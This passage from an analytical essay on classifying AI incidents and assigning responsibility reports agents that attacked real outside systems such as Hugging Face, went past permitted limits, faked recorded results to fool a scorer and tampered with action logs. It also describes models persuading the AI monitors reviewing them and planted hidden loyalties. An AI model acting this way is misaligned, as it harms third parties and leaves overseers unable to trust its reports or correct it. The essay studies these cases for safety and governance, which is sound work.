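OpenAI and METR differ over what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks so that they could cheat. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. It analyzed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. When METR assigned each agent one main motive, it classified about 60% as interested in the scorer and about 30% as interested in solutions. The researchers had no time to check these classifications closely,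 and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, METR's explanation fits the rest of its evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

This difference affects how developers should fix the problem. They can keep answers out of reach if agents are trying to get them, but hiding the answers won't remove a goal of deceiving whatever evaluates the agents. That goal would be a bigger problem in a self-improvement loop, which depends on its evaluator even more than a test does.

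The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject data obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they could already generate. This false belief helps explain why they went to Hugging Face, but the attack was still not a mistake, because they knew whose systems they were entering.

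### Tracing the cause back through training

OpenAI looked for when the behaviour first appeared, much as the payroll company would look for its first harmful version. It found agents leaving notes for one another during training in May, two months before the attack. It also used AI-assisted reviews of recorded reasoning to measure how often related behaviour occurred. During one of the training runs used to produce the model that did most of the damage, agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits more and more often. In one task, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent took control of the computer to change the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding.

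That is good evidence of how the behaviour could have grown, because the reward came after the act and made similar acts more likely. It is weaker evidence that these rewards caused the attack, because OpenAI does not report training a second model without them.

The tasks themselves contributed to the incident. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI says that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198, which would make an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer could also be more likely to join the exchange. These comparisons come from a single event, though, and the unsolved tasks may differ from the rest in other ways.

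OpenAI ran something close to a one-change test. It built an evaluation of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, then gave the model the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, this could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100, a much larger effect than the explicit limits had in the invented payroll reruns. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A model that stays within bounds only when instructed to may still be misaligned without those instructions.

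An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR could not query the model to repeat the experiment, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that METR had a record of what the agents did and could not test what they would have done under other conditions.

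OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The underlying tendency may therefore have been common even if that combination was rare. It is also unclear how far the agents treated one another's requests as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and an agent that mistakes a stranger's message for a legitimate order has a different fault from one that knowingly ignores its orders.

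### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking evaluations. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, they were in fact online. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.)

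The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, and it makes the first steps of each attack look like mistakes. The models' prompt was to break into something, and it set no limits on where to look. Their actions after they saw signs that the targets were real are harder to excuse, and these varied by model.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop for that reason. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's description of the runs includes that reasoning for only two of them.

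Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, and never reconsidered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realized the company was real.

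One faulty connection therefore led to behaviour that fits different labels. The research model's break-in looks like a mistake that it corrected. Opus 4.7 kept going after it had the relevant fact, so at least part of its attack was an alignment failure. Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. If it honestly misread its surroundings, it made a mistake. But if training had taught it to accept any argument that let it finish the task, then it caused the harm knowingly by Google DeepMind's fuller definition, even if the belief it wrote down was sincere. Anthropic cautions that the three scenarios were not a controlled comparison. A proper test of the difference would put all three models through one scenario, with the same clues that the target is real.

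Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the assessment contradicts the company's July explanation and that Anthropic had found the model's reasoning biased. Anthropic was most concerned about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. By then there was another reason to doubt that the faulty connection fully explained the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

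The earliest harmful version that a search finds may not be the first. The September assessment added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and moved the earliest known case from April back to January 2026. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, because it relied on an AI agent to find the tests that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. The company found the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

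### How far to trust recorded reasoning

In both investigations, much of the evidence about motive came from what the models wrote before acting. This evidence is probably most reliable when it counts against the model. If an agent writes that it has no permission and then proceeds, it had nothing to gain by making that up. But a claim that everything is a simulation would give the agent an excuse, so investigators need some independent reason to believe it.

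The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter the record of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, which may be unusual. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what models write in their chains of thought. Training models to produce innocent-looking reasoning could make their reasoning less revealing without removing the behaviour. In a self-improvement loop, this could happen without anyone choosing it, if the evaluator reads the reasoning and gives lower scores to versions whose reasoning reveals that they broke rules.

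The record of actions can also be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. These were small experiments, easy to spot, and were meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found the faked results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to different logs, so an investigator should ask which record each party checked.

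Investigators also need AI to read this much material, and its reviews may be unreliable. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the submission. METR caught none of its AI reviewers lying but could not rule it out. noze describes a similar failure in Anthropic's case, where a model's reasoning persuaded the monitor checking it. Investigators might reduce the problem by using a different model as the reviewer and hiding the original model's reasoning until the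 reviewer has judged its actions.

Reruns can also mislead investigators, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The usual worry is that it will then behave better than it would in real use, leading the payroll company to underestimate the danger. The Anthropic incidents suggest that it could also behave worse. Those models attacked real systems partly because they believed nothing was real, so a version that recognises the sealed network as a test might break in more often than it would outside. Investigators can compare runs where the agent mentions a test with runs where it does not, but an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

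### Who chooses the label

A company that investigates its own model has an interest in the result. Calling an incident a "misconfigured test" suggests a fault that engineers can fix in a week, while calling it "misalignment" raises doubts about the model and perhaps about others trained the same way. In its July post, Anthropic favoured the "misconfigured test" explanation and contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's. OpenAI accepted the more damaging label but stressed that the model was a prototype and that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. A label that focuses on the model can draw attention away from such failures.

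A company can report accurately on its own systems even when it has an interest in the result. Anthropic published the assessment that undercut its own first account, and OpenAI released evidence that its training had rewarded some of the behaviour. But outsiders can only check what a company lets them see. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and allowed METR to quote no more than thirty passages of raw reasoning. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI was forthcoming. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

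The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR lacked both kinds of access at OpenAI, and the payroll company's supplier would need them to test a claim that the agent had simply made a mistake.

Early labels also spread. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the harm to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry is an AI-generated summary and carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. It is dated 1 September, eight days before Anthropic revised its account.

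## Mixed cases and the dispute over keeping the two labels

An investigator with full access and no stake in the result may still find that two labels fit an incident, or that none does. The table gives six variants of the payroll company's break-in. In each, the sixth version of an agent breaks into the supplier's server and copies files, and the investigators know how it came to do so.

| Variant | Classification | Reason |
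|---|---|---|
| The AI developer runs the loop itself to get the supplier's files | Misuse, though not by Google DeepMind's definition | The developer wanted the harm and the agent did as it was told |
| The head of security sees the agent scanning other firms' servers and keeps it running | Alignment failure, with recklessness by the operator | She wanted no break-in but knew that one might happen |
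| She orders the theft of one price list, and the agent also breaks into eleven other firms | Misuse at the supplier, misuse and misalignment together at the other eleven | The extra break-ins needed both her order and the agent's pursuit of its score |
| An engineer at the developer has planted a hidden loyalty, and the agent steals for him | Misuse by the engineer and misalignment in the model | The agent serves him against the developer and the payroll company |
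| A stranger's false guide convinces the agent that the server belongs to the payroll company | Misuse by the stranger, with a mistake by the agent that can become misalignment | The stranger wanted the harm and deceived the agent |
| Every payroll firm stops reading changes because its competitors have | Alignment failure or mistake at this firm, structural risk across the industry | One firm's checks could have prevented this break-in but not the next firm's |

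### Harm that the developer wants

If the developer orders the break-in, the deliberate theft falls outside all four of Google DeepMind's risk categories. The definitions of misuse and misalignment cover only harm against the developer's intent. The theft is not a mistake, because the agent knows what it is doing, and it is not a structural risk, because different behaviour by one company would have prevented it.

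*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose, has a similar gap. Following terms in the European Union's AI Act, its coders decide whether a harm came from the provider's intended use of the system or from misuse. Under that rule, harm from a tool built for burglary and used for burglary would count as coming from intended use. When the coders find misuse, they can attribute it to the deployer, a user or a third party, but not to the provider.

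*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies by asking yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. It asks whether one group is primarily accountable for the technology, whether that group expected a major impact on society or a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. Harm intended by a criminal developer counts as "criminal weaponization", and harm intended by a government counts as "state weaponization". But an operator who uses an innocent developer's model to commit crimes has no obvious place in this scheme, because the questions concern only the creators.

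The simplest fix is to drop the clause about the developer's intent and count as misuse any harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Somebody then has to decide which harms count, since an army that builds a hacking model will say that its attacks are lawful. The clause leaves that decision to the developer, which is reasonable in a developer's plan for stopping other people but useless when the developer is the culprit. This variant is a counterexample to one definition of misuse, but not to the distinction between misuse and misalignment, because it is clear who wanted the files.

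### Recklessness

In the second variant, nobody wanted a break-in. The head of security read the scan logs after round five, understood that the agent might go further, and kept it running because the count was good. The two-question test counts this as misuse combined with misalignment. That seems too harsh, because unlike a thief, she would have been relieved if nothing had happened.

Criminal law has a category, recklessness, for people like her. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) places recklessness between intent and negligence and describes it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a person who drives knowing that the brakes are bad.

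One reader of the online essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested using the whole legal scale of culpability for AI. It runs from intended harm, through a known side effect, a known chance of harm and a chance that the person should have known about, to harm that nobody could have expected. The head of security could be anywhere on this scale. She might want the files, or she might want only a high count but be certain that the agent will break in to get it. She might see a break-in as a real possibility, she might never open a log that any competent manager would read, or the logs might have shown nothing to warn her.

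*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) separates recklessness into two parts. In British law, the accused must have been aware of the risk, and the risk must have been unreasonable by an objective standard. The awareness has to be fairly specific. Everyone who runs an improvement loop knows that such loops sometimes go wrong, and if that were enough, every operator would be reckless. The head of security knew from the scan logs that this particular agent was scanning these particular servers. The risk was also unreasonable, because she could have paused the agent for a day while somebody found out why it was scanning them.

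Recklessness requires awareness, so the staff who approved four rounds of changes on the score alone cannot have been reckless about outside scans they never saw, though they may have been negligent. A company that fears a charge of recklessness therefore has some reason not to look. Investigators can reduce that incentive by recording what people could easily have seen as well as what they saw.

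### A theft that gets out of hand

In the third variant, the head of security wants the supplier's price list, and she scores each version by the number of files it brings back. Version six fetches the price list and then breaks into eleven other companies to get more files.

No single label fits all twelve break-ins. The first is misuse, because the manager ordered it and the agent obeyed. The other eleven required both her misuse and the agent's misalignment, because a well-meaning manager would not have ordered any theft and a faithful agent would have stopped after taking the price list.

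The theft of the price list also depended on some alignment. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, people cannot carry out an intentional plan through a system they cannot control. An agent that ignored her entirely might have done more damage or less, but she could not have used it to steal the list.

### Insiders and strangers

In the fourth variant, the engineer has given the model a hidden loyalty to himself, and version six steals the files because he would want them. The agent is aligned with the engineer, since it is trying to do what he wants, but not with the developer or the payroll company. Google DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both apply, because the engineer modified the model to cause harm and the model knowingly causes it, in each case against the developer's intent. If the developer recorded only the misalignment, it might retrain the model and leave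 the engineer free to tamper with the next one, whereas recording only the misuse might lead it to dismiss him and keep a model that is still loyal to him.

A model can keep a planted loyalty after the person who planted it has stopped wanting it. Suppose the engineer resigns, regrets the plan and tells nobody, and three rounds later a new version steals from another supplier on his behalf. His deliberate tampering is still a cause of the theft, but the model is now misaligned with everyone, including him, because nobody wants the theft any more.

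In the fifth variant, the stranger who wrote the false guide wanted the harm. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse concerns a "user", a term that fits the stranger poorly because they have never had an account. The codebook in *Whose Risks Count?* fits better because it includes attackers who act on a system or through it.

The label for the agent's part changes as the loop runs. In round two the agent has read a false statement and has no way to know the truth, so attacking the server is a mistake. By round four the training service has retrained the agent's weights on records that repeat the falsehood. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons for harm, which make a system misaligned under their fuller definition. The agent has therefore gone from mistaken to misaligned, although the stranger did nothing more and the agent behaves the same as before.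 This result is odd, but the agent has changed, because deleting the note would no longer remove its false belief.

### One break-in or an industry of them

In the sixth variant, every payroll firm stops reading its agents' changes because a firm that reads them will fall behind. If this company had kept reading them, it could have prevented its own agent's break-in, so investigators should still ask whether that agent was misaligned or mistaken.

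One firm's conduct has little effect on the chance of a break-in somewhere in the industry. Suppose 50 firms run such agents, and each has an independent 4% chance of a break-in this year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. If a single firm resumes its checks and eliminates its risk, the chance falls only to 86.5%. If all 50 resume them and each reduces its risk to 0.5%, it falls to about 22%. One firm and its agent mainly caused the break-in at this supplier, but the high chance that some supplier would suffer one is structural.

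Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* develops their point by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk.

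Critch and Russell have a separate category, "diffusion of responsibility", for harm from technology that no single group is primarily accountable for. One of their examples is the flash crash of 2010, when share-trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the American stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. The payroll industry differs somewhat, because each agent belongs to a firm that could have read the agent's changes.

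### Krueger's case against "accident or misuse"

Some researchers think the labels do more harm than good. Grace found them less helpful for specific scenarios, and the machine learning researcher David Krueger later attacked them more directly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

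Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because other people will bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Calling the resulting disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable, when the risk was obvious and people did not take it seriously enough. Calling it "misuse" suggests that someone set out to cause it. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. The head of security who keeps her straying agent for the sake of its count makes the same trade on a small scale.

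In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's paper, denied that "accident" excuses anyone. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, he said, and people blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he still worried that people who think in terms of accidents will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

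Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. Another reader, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that people who work on road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it implies that nobody was at fault. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

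Byrnes had a better answer to Krueger that doesn't depend on the word "accident". He argued that people need some way to distinguish an AI disaster that the people who switched on the system wanted from one they did not. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that warnings about AI concern the first kind, however often he explains that he means the second. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and that people should simply say what they mean. That is good advice, but anyone who follows it still has to say whether somebody wanted the outcome.

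Byrnes agreed that the two labels are a poor way to divide existential risk. He imagined two countries at war that each tell their AI to help them win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Neither AI does anything its designers had ruled out, and he would not necessarily call either country's conduct misuse.

Krueger's objection refutes the claim that every harm is either an accident or misuse. He later clarified that he was objecting to this claim more than to either word by itself. Splitting "accident" into misalignment and mistakes solves part of the problem, because neither term implies that nobody was to blame. But no term in the four-part vocabulary describes a reckless person. Sebastian Farquhar, also in the discussion, placed negligent harm between accident and misuse. Recording negligence separately seems clearer, because whether the head of security was reckless and whether her agent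 was misaligned are different questions, and classifying the second variant requires answering both.

Rob Bensinger gave a reason not to go further and rename the whole category "recklessness", as another reader had proposed. Researchers who do not feel reckless at work would think the warning was meant for somebody else. People would also argue about psychology when they should be examining the AI. The payroll company could easily spend weeks on what its head of security was thinking while version six stayed in service.

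Bensinger also had a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with an AI that he cannot control, the disaster counts as an accident, because what he wanted makes no difference. The rule is sensible when the outcome would have been the same whatever the person wanted. It gives the wrong answer for the third variant, where the agent would not have broken into companies without the order to steal.

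### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he did at OpenAI, suggests that it often does not matter whether a person or a system wanted the harm, though Krueger's critics assume that it does. When AI systems were tools, a person who misused one had to direct the work, but once they are agents, the person only has to tell one to do something by itself. After that first step, Ngo argues, the process looks much like that of an AI acting on its own account.

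He finds the same overlap in the technical work. Developers monitor users to prevent misuse and models to detect misalignment, and they use many of the same tools for both. Looking for a model that behaves well until it detects a chance to pursue another aim is similar to looking for one in which somebody has planted a trigger. Even secret messages between AIs resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round a model's safety training, because both are inputs that make a model do something bad.

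Ngo also objects that each label covers very different threats. Discussions of AI and biological weapons usually focus on terrorists who download an open model, although military programmes have probably built most of the worst weapons. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, and open models might even help defenders against states. Misalignment varies as much, since a misaligned model on a lone server poses a different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one in use throughout a major army.

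Ngo therefore proposes to study "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that are trying to take power illegitimately. Either the humans or the AIs may be in charge of such a group, and nobody may know which. He says defenders can usually approach the problem the same way in all of these cases.

The proposal deals well with two of the six variants. A criminal developer and its obedient model would be a coalition if they sought power, whatever the developer intended, and so would the engineer and the model loyal to him. The proposal helps less with the reckless manager, the deceived agent or the careless industry, where nobody is trying to take power.

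The claim about the first step is also too strong. Suppose the payroll company suspends the head of security and cancels her instructions, but leaves the agent running with an honest assignment. The thefts should end if the agent was stealing only because she told it to, but they may well continue if it was stealing to raise its count. The logs of the original break-in might look identical in both cases, and the difference appears only when somebody intervenes. However, Ngo was classifying future threats, and someone planning defences before anything has happened may not need to distinguish the two cases.

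The standard defence of keeping the labels is that hostile users and hostile systems call for different remedies, which is the reason Shah and colleagues gave for their grouping. Ngo's examples weaken this defence, and the Google DeepMind paper itself recommends monitoring and access limits against both. But some differences remain. Misalignment is a property of the model, so in principle investigators could find it, for given inputs, by studying the model alone. They could never find misuse that way because it also depends on the user. For example, two managers could give the same instruction to the same model when only one of them might be stealing.

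A developer can treat a model as an untrusted insider by restricting what it can reach and watching what it does. Shah and colleagues hope that such measures would prevent severe harm even from a misaligned model. But the measures would not make the model try its best to align its successor, which only an aligned model would do. This matters especially for self-improvement, because a company that relies on each version to build the next needs to know more than that it has contained a possible coalition.

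The strongest reason to keep both labels is that reducing one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this dilemma for future AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work. If the AI is misaligned, it may take control from humanity, but if it is aligned, the people who direct it may use it to take control themselves. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although a technique could in principle avoid this.

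The same trade-off can occur with ordinary agents. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents like the payroll company's, and 50 of the managers are dishonest. The agents stray into other firms' servers for 10% of the honest managers and steal successfully for 40% of the dishonest ones, causing 95 unintended break-ins and 20 thefts. A better training method then makes the agents more faithful, so they stray for only 2% of the honest managers but steal successfully for 90% of the dishonest ones. Unintended break-ins fall to 19 and thefts rise to 45, which lowers the total from 115 to 64. Someone who counted only the total would see an improvement and miss that managers intended most of the remaining break-ins.

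So Ngo's argument does not defeat the distinction, but it does show that the two labels are a poor guide to a threat's severity, which depends more on who has the system and how widely they have deployed it.

### When each makes the other worse

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that misuse makes misalignment more likely, and that some of the largest risks come from the combination. His argument rests on the idea of an unwanted drive, a persistent pattern of behaviour that nobody built into the system and that pushes towards an outcome nobody wanted. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed such a drive in 2023 when it insisted that the year was 2022 and tried to manipulate a user into agreeing, whereas a chatbot that only invents a fact is making an error.

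Steinhardt expects varied training to limit most drives. A drive that dominated everything a model did would lower the model's score on other tasks, so the model would learn to limit it, much as thirst goes away after a drink. Further training on a narrow task can remove the limit if the drive is consistently useful for that task. An agent retrained over many rounds and rewarded only for finding flaws is in roughly this position, even if its manager is honest.

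A malicious operator makes alignment failure more likely, because crimes such as hacking reward more aggressive behaviour than ordinary assistance does, and because people who misuse AI are likely to be less cautious about how they train it. Steinhardt imagines that an AI used for an attack like North Korea's on Sony in 2014 might acquire a general drive to infect new targets and copy itself, and do damage far beyond Sony. The eleven extra break-ins in the third variant could have happened this way.

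Later experiments support part of his argument. Betley and colleagues, for instance, trained models to supply insecure code, and the models then gave misaligned answers about subjects unrelated to programming. Those experiments did not involve real criminals, but they make it plausible that training a model to deceive others would produce one that also deceives its trainer. Alignment failures can also make an agent easier to misuse. The loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues measured would have this effect.

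If two causes strengthen each other, the harm can't be divided neatly between them. Suppose the chance of a break-in over six rounds is 1% with an honest manager and careful training. It rises to 5% if only the manager is dishonest, 5% if only the training is careless, and 25% if both are true. Each cause alone adds 4 percentage points, but together they add 24. The extra 16 points come from the combination, and correcting either cause would remove them. An investigator who had to choose one label would leave out a cause whose removal would have cut the risk from 25% to 5%.

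None of this is a reason to give up the labels, and Steinhardt does not say it is. His claim that misuse increases misalignment depends on the two being different. He shows only that one case can carry both labels, which Shah and colleagues accept. They expect that applying the defences for misuse and for misalignment will usually still be productive in mixed cases, but say that researchers should also look for defences specific to combinations. Such a defence may be needed when a stranger plants a falsehood in an agent's notes and retraining then builds it into the weights, because the company could block the stranger and correct the notes and the agent could still believe the server is its own.

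## Who is responsible under each classification

However investigators classify the payroll company's break-in, the supplier will want to know who is responsible. That can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, or who owes the victim compensation, and a person can be responsible in one of these senses without the others. A van driver who faints without warning and hits a parked car causes damage but deserves no blame, and her employer may still have to pay for the repair. A drunk driver who gets home safely deserves blame, although he harmed nobody and owes no compensation.

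When an improvement loop does harm, causing the harm, deserving blame for it and owing compensation can be separate matters. Suppose two companies run identical loops with identical care, and by chance only one of the agents breaks into a supplier's server. Both companies took the same risk and deserve the same blame, but only one has a victim to compensate. The agent caused the break-in, but it owns nothing and is not a legal person, so any compensation has to come from people or companies.

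### How each label shifts responsibility

People have traditionally divided responsibility for machines between the maker and the user. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), illustrates the division with a candle. People hold a user responsible if he burns down his house while using a candle normally, but they hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. On his account, an operating manual, written or implicit, transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do.

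The two labels divide responsibility in the same way. "Misuse" suggests that the model did what its operator wanted, which shifts responsibility to the operator. "Misalignment" suggests that the model, like the exploding candle, did something its operator had no reason to expect, which shifts responsibility to the developer that trained it. The payroll company and the AI developer therefore each have a reason to argue for one label, whatever the evidence. A developer that runs its own loop, as Anthropic does, has no other company to pass responsibility to.

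Both shifts are weaker if the other party could have foreseen the harm. Criminals will obviously want a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a developer can estimate before release how much it would help them, as OpenAI did when it retrained its open model the way an attacker might. If the head of security planned the theft, she deserves most of the blame, but the developer deserves some too if it knew how readily its model would attack a stranger's server and sold it without any check on how customers used it.

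An operator can also be at fault for drift that it should have checked for. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent's own notes could nearly halve its refusals of requests for malicious code, so a company that starts a loop today has reason to know that version six may not behave like version one. The payroll company's staff approved four rounds of changes based on the score alone. If the agent was already reporting flaws on outside machines, they would have seen this by checking the list.

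Foreseeing harm in this sense means foreseeing its kind, not its details. People at the payroll company only had to see that an agent scored on the number of flaws it reports might look for them on machines the company does not own. They did not have to predict that version six would attack this supplier in this week. What people can foresee also changes over time, so an operator of a hacking agent had a better excuse in 2024 than after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

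### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that the old division of responsibility does not work for machines that learn. He thinks it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. He begins with a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

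He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since it went into use.

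Matthias concludes that society must either stop using machines that learn, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. Better engineering would not remove the gap, because a system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors to learn. Inspection works on older expert systems, which store knowledge as rules a person can read and correct, but not on a neural network's weights.

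The payroll company's break-in seems to fit this description if nobody intended it. The head of security did not tell the agent to enter the supplier's server, and the AI developer did not choose the score or the records that the agent learned from. Nobody could have predicted the attack from the weights of version six. By Matthias's test, neither the head of security nor the developer controlled the break-in, so neither deserves blame for it. Self-improvement appears to widen the gap, because each round takes the agent further from anything a person chose.

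### Answering for the decision to run the loop

One reply is that people are responsible for starting a process even when they cannot predict its exact result. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day does not know whose barn will catch fire, but he knows that the fire may spread. Similarly, the payroll company chose a score that did not account for who owned the software, and it stopped reading the changes. It knew both facts and could have acted differently, so these decisions meet Matthias's own conditions for responsibility even if the break-in does not.

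Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers. He sets the point aside as a different question, and adds that there may have been no safer lift to choose. That defence is reasonable for someone with no alternative, but the payroll company could have blocked the agent from every machine outside its own network, gone back to an earlier version, or paid people to look for the flaws.

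The reply works less well for a careful company. Suppose the payroll company had read every change, tested every version in a sealed network and counted only flaws in its own software. The agent might still have inherited a disregard for other people's systems from training data that looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues showed in July 2025 that lists of numbers can pass on traits in this way, but hardly anyone could have expected it before then. Running a useful process with reasonable care is not wrong, so in this case nobody seems to deserve blame, and Matthias's gap is real. But it is smaller than he suggests, and it shrinks as researchers document more ways for a loop to fail.

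Victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of such accidents. Strict liability can also compensate victims, by making a company pay for certain harms whether or not it was careless, and it can make companies more careful. Suppose a loop has a 4% chance each year of a break-in that costs outsiders $500,000, and that spending $15,000 a year to read the changes and restrict the agent's access would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $20,000 to $2,500 a year, so a company that must pay for any break-in gains by spending $15,000 to save $17,500. If the company could avoid payment by showing that nobody could have predicted the attack, it would save the $15,000 by skipping the precaution and would have a reason to know as little as possible about its agent.

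Some industries decide in advance who is responsible for an automated system. American broker-dealers, for example, must name the individuals who supervise theirs, according to the National Law Review article on AI governance. The article suggests that a company running a highly autonomous AI system could also name a senior person, who would have the authority to pause the system and understand it well enough to know when to do so. That person would need both. If the payroll company named its head of security but gave her no time to read the changes, she would take the blame for a process she did not control, which is the unfairness that worries Matthias.

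### The new European product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a court could find an agent defective without deciding whether it was misaligned or mistaken.

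The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and no court had applied it to AI by then. Each member state must also pass a law to put it into effect. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only two that had done so, Hungary and Croatia. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

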